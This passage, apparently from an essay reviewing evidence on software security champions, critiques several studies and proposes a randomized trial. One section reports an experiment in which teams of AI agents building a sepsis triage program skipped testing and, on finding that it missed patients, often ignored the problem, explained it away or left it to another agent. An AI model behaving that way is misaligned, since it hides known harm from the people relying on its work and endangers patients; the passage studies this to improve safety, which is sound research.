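The latest edition came out in February 2026 and covers 111 firms. Black Duck (2026) says AI has become the biggest influence on security priorities, but the changes it highlights mostly concern AI-written code, not the abuse of AI features.

### More security staff, more security activities

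In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analysed 12 years of data from 211 companies in BSIMM, a survey Migues helped create. They found that companies with more security staff, counting champions, carried out more of the 73 activities that central security teams usually handle. The correlation was 0.69. They say that this explains 69% of the variation between companies, but the right figure is the square of the correlation, about 48%.

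The correlation was only 0.56 when Weir and colleagues left champions out of the count, which is mildly encouraging. But companies with more developers also carried out more activities, and the article reports each correlation separately instead of comparing companies of similar size. A rich company can afford more security staff, more champions and more activities. Weir and colleagues still recommend that companies build up their champions as much as possible. This may be good advice, but the data can't show that a company which did so would become more secure, or even take on more activities.

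At least half of the 211 companies had no champions, and many of the 70 that assessors visited more than once had created or abandoned a champions programme between visits. A study that covers only existing programmes leaves out the ones that failed.

Kwon and Johnson used actual security failures as the outcome in a study of 2,386 healthcare organisations, which Weir, Migues and colleagues describe in *Infiltrating Security into Development*. Organisations that invested in security before an incident had lower failure rates than those that invested afterwards. This is closer to what a company wants to know, but it is again a correlation, and it covers security spending of all kinds.

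### What lasts after consultants and workshops

*Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller et al., 2017) studies an agile team after consultants had attacked its product and trained its developers. The team now had proof that its own software was vulnerable, which should be more persuasive than a general course. But security didn't become part of its routine, because pressure to add features took up the team's attention and its usual way of planning work had no place for security. This was only one team, but it shows how commercial pressure can undo an improvement without anyone deciding against it. Looking for new flaws has no obvious end, unlike fixing a list of known ones, so it has to compete with features in every planning meeting.

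*Using Workshops to Improve Security in Software Development Teams* (Weir, 2020) describes a cheaper approach for teams without security experts. In one trial, three software organisations received six hours of workshops over three months, an amount of time even a small company could spare. Interviews before and after suggested that the teams had become more motivated to think about security and knew more ways to deal with it. However, the trial had no control group, and nobody attacked the teams' software to see whether it had become safer. People who have spent months in workshops with a researcher may also be inclined to say that the workshops helped.

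### Using reports from outside hackers

The master's thesis *OWASP Secure Coding Practices Checklist and Training* (Šmarjov, 2020) uses a better outcome measure, the security flaws that outsiders reported to a technology company with about 300 software engineers. The company pays for such reports, and between 2015 and 2019 it paid $366,100 for 522 valid ones. Šmarjov traced the reports to 78 projects that had added features to the company's web application, and compared projects whose teams had completed a security checklist with those whose teams hadn't. The thesis also compares projects by whether their lead had taken part in a training exercise in which teams defend a small network against attacks.

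| Projects | Number | With at least one reported flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist completed | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| Checklist not completed | 33 | 15 (45%) |
| Lead trained | 50 | 12 (24%) |
| Lead not trained | 28 | 13 (46%) |

Both differences were statistically significant. Šmarjov's figure of 2.92, which Braz and colleagues cite, is an odds ratio. The percentage of projects with a flaw was about twice as high without the checklist. Among the 25 projects with flaws, those that had used the checklist had less severe flaws. Training the lead made no significant difference to severity.

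A trained project lead is much like a security champion, because the lead had to make sure the team completed its checks. The result is therefore some of the best available evidence that one trained person can help a whole team.

However, nobody assigned the checklist or the training at random. A team that works through a list of 202 requirements is probably careful in other ways, and a developer who leads projects and takes up training may be more capable than average. Šmarjov also accepted the completed checklists without verifying them.

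The comparison would also make the checklist look more effective than it was if teams became more likely to use it over time, because outsiders had less time to find flaws in later projects before the data ended. They had a year for a project that finished in late 2018, but a few weeks for one that finished in December 2019.

### Why careful projects can report more flaws

Reported flaws can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan and colleagues (2022) studied packages from npm and PyPI, two large public collections of free software. They used Scorecard, a tool that automatically checks a project for practices such as code review and gives it an overall score. Packages with higher scores had more reported vulnerabilities.

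Good practices probably didn't make the software worse. The number of reported flaws depends on both how many exist and what share of them people find and report. If people report 80% of the 10 flaws in a careful project and 20% of the 20 flaws in a careless one, the careful project will have eight reported flaws and the careless one four. Popular packages attract more people looking for flaws and are also more likely to have the staff to follow good practices. Projects that publish a security policy tell people where to send reports. Some projects may also have adopted the practices because of earlier flaws.

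A later study of npm, *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025), accounted for other differences between packages and linked the practices with fewer vulnerabilities. The question is therefore still open for free software, and Scorecard can't measure whether a project has anything like a champion. As with Microsoft's vulnerability counts, a rise in reported flaws after a company appoints champions wouldn't show the programme had failed.

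### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repeat the same project with and without a champion, about 30 times for each arrangement they tested. Researchers can rarely do this in a real company.

In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and the business target, much like a product team whose testing would delay a launch.

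Either one agent or a team of nine did the whole job. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same AI model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

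The agents' records help explain why. Agents in teams were less likely to try out the finished program, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team worked. In one version, the project manager made one programmer the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change anyone's code. In another, the manager wrote a document setting out what the program had to do to be safe. The table shows each arrangement's gain over an ordinary team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught, averaged across the five models.

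| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24.1 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 |

Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. About three quarters of the safety lead's effect came from the team more often testing the program, noticing the harm and trying to fix it. The document seems to have worked by making the agents more cautious instead.

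The lead was less reliable in a second task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller there, at 3 to 17 points. A lead alone helped with some models but not others, while a lead and a document together nearly closed the gap for every model but one. In a third task, writing proposals for consulting clients, an independent ethics lead made one model's teams score higher on ethics than a single agent did, as rated by another AI model.

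### What the agents' behaviour suggests about people

The idea behind the experiment came from research on people, including studies of bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. The idea also fits the code review experiment, where some reviewers said finding the flaw wasn't their responsibility. So it seems plausible that naming one person would help human teams too.

The experiment casts some doubt on the popular advice to make security everyone's job, which Microsoft's president gave Congress after the Recall episode. Agents that were all told they were responsible for security did little better than agents given no such instruction. People may respond differently, because a developer can take pride in secure work or worry about what colleagues think.

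Authority may be the most important difference. The agents' safety lead could rewrite any part of the program, and no manager was waiting to launch it. A human champion often has to persuade colleagues to change their code, and may get a worse performance review for causing a delay. The experiment supports giving somebody both the responsibility and the power to fix problems, but it provides much less evidence about champions who can only give advice.

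The findings may apply more directly to companies that have teams of AI agents build their features. But all five models were Anthropic's, so other companies' agents could behave differently. Two of the four researchers also work at Anthropic. The agents' instructions stated the danger, and nobody asked the agents to imagine how a stranger might abuse the program.

### A trial that would settle the question

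A trial of security champions would need teams that are about to build an AI feature and that each have a volunteer for the role, because teams with a volunteer may be more careful than teams without one. The researchers would randomly choose which champions start immediately and which start a year later. Every team would get the same short training and a reminder to think about abuse, because a reminder alone helped developers in the password experiments. Any difference between the groups would then come from the champion.

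Each champion would get a fixed half-day a week, which the product manager couldn't take back, and the power to hold up a launch until a named senior manager overruled the decision in writing. Just before release, outside testers who didn't know which teams had champions would spend 40 hours attacking each feature. The main outcome would be the share of features in which they caused serious harm, as defined in advance. This would avoid the problem with reported flaws, because every feature would be tested for the same amount of time.

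The number of teams depends on how much champions help. If *p*₁ is the share of features with a serious flaw in one group and *p*₂ the share in the other, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance requires roughly this many teams in each group:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The trial needs about 40 teams in each group to detect a drop in the share from 60% to 30%, but about 385 in each group to detect a drop to 50%, which is probably impractical. A trial with 80 teams in total could detect a large effect from champions but might miss a modest one.

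At an assumed $100 an hour, attacking 80 features would cost $320,000, less than a third of what one week's delay cost the company in the worked example. Few companies release 80 AI features in a year, so several would have to take part. Microsoft's red team has already tested more than 80 products, so the amount of testing seems manageable. It may be harder to find companies willing to assign champions to teams by lottery.

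A third group of champions with the same half-day but only the power to advise would show how much the power to delay a launch matters. The researchers should also record every abuse case a champion raised, whether the team tested it, and who decided to release the feature anyway.
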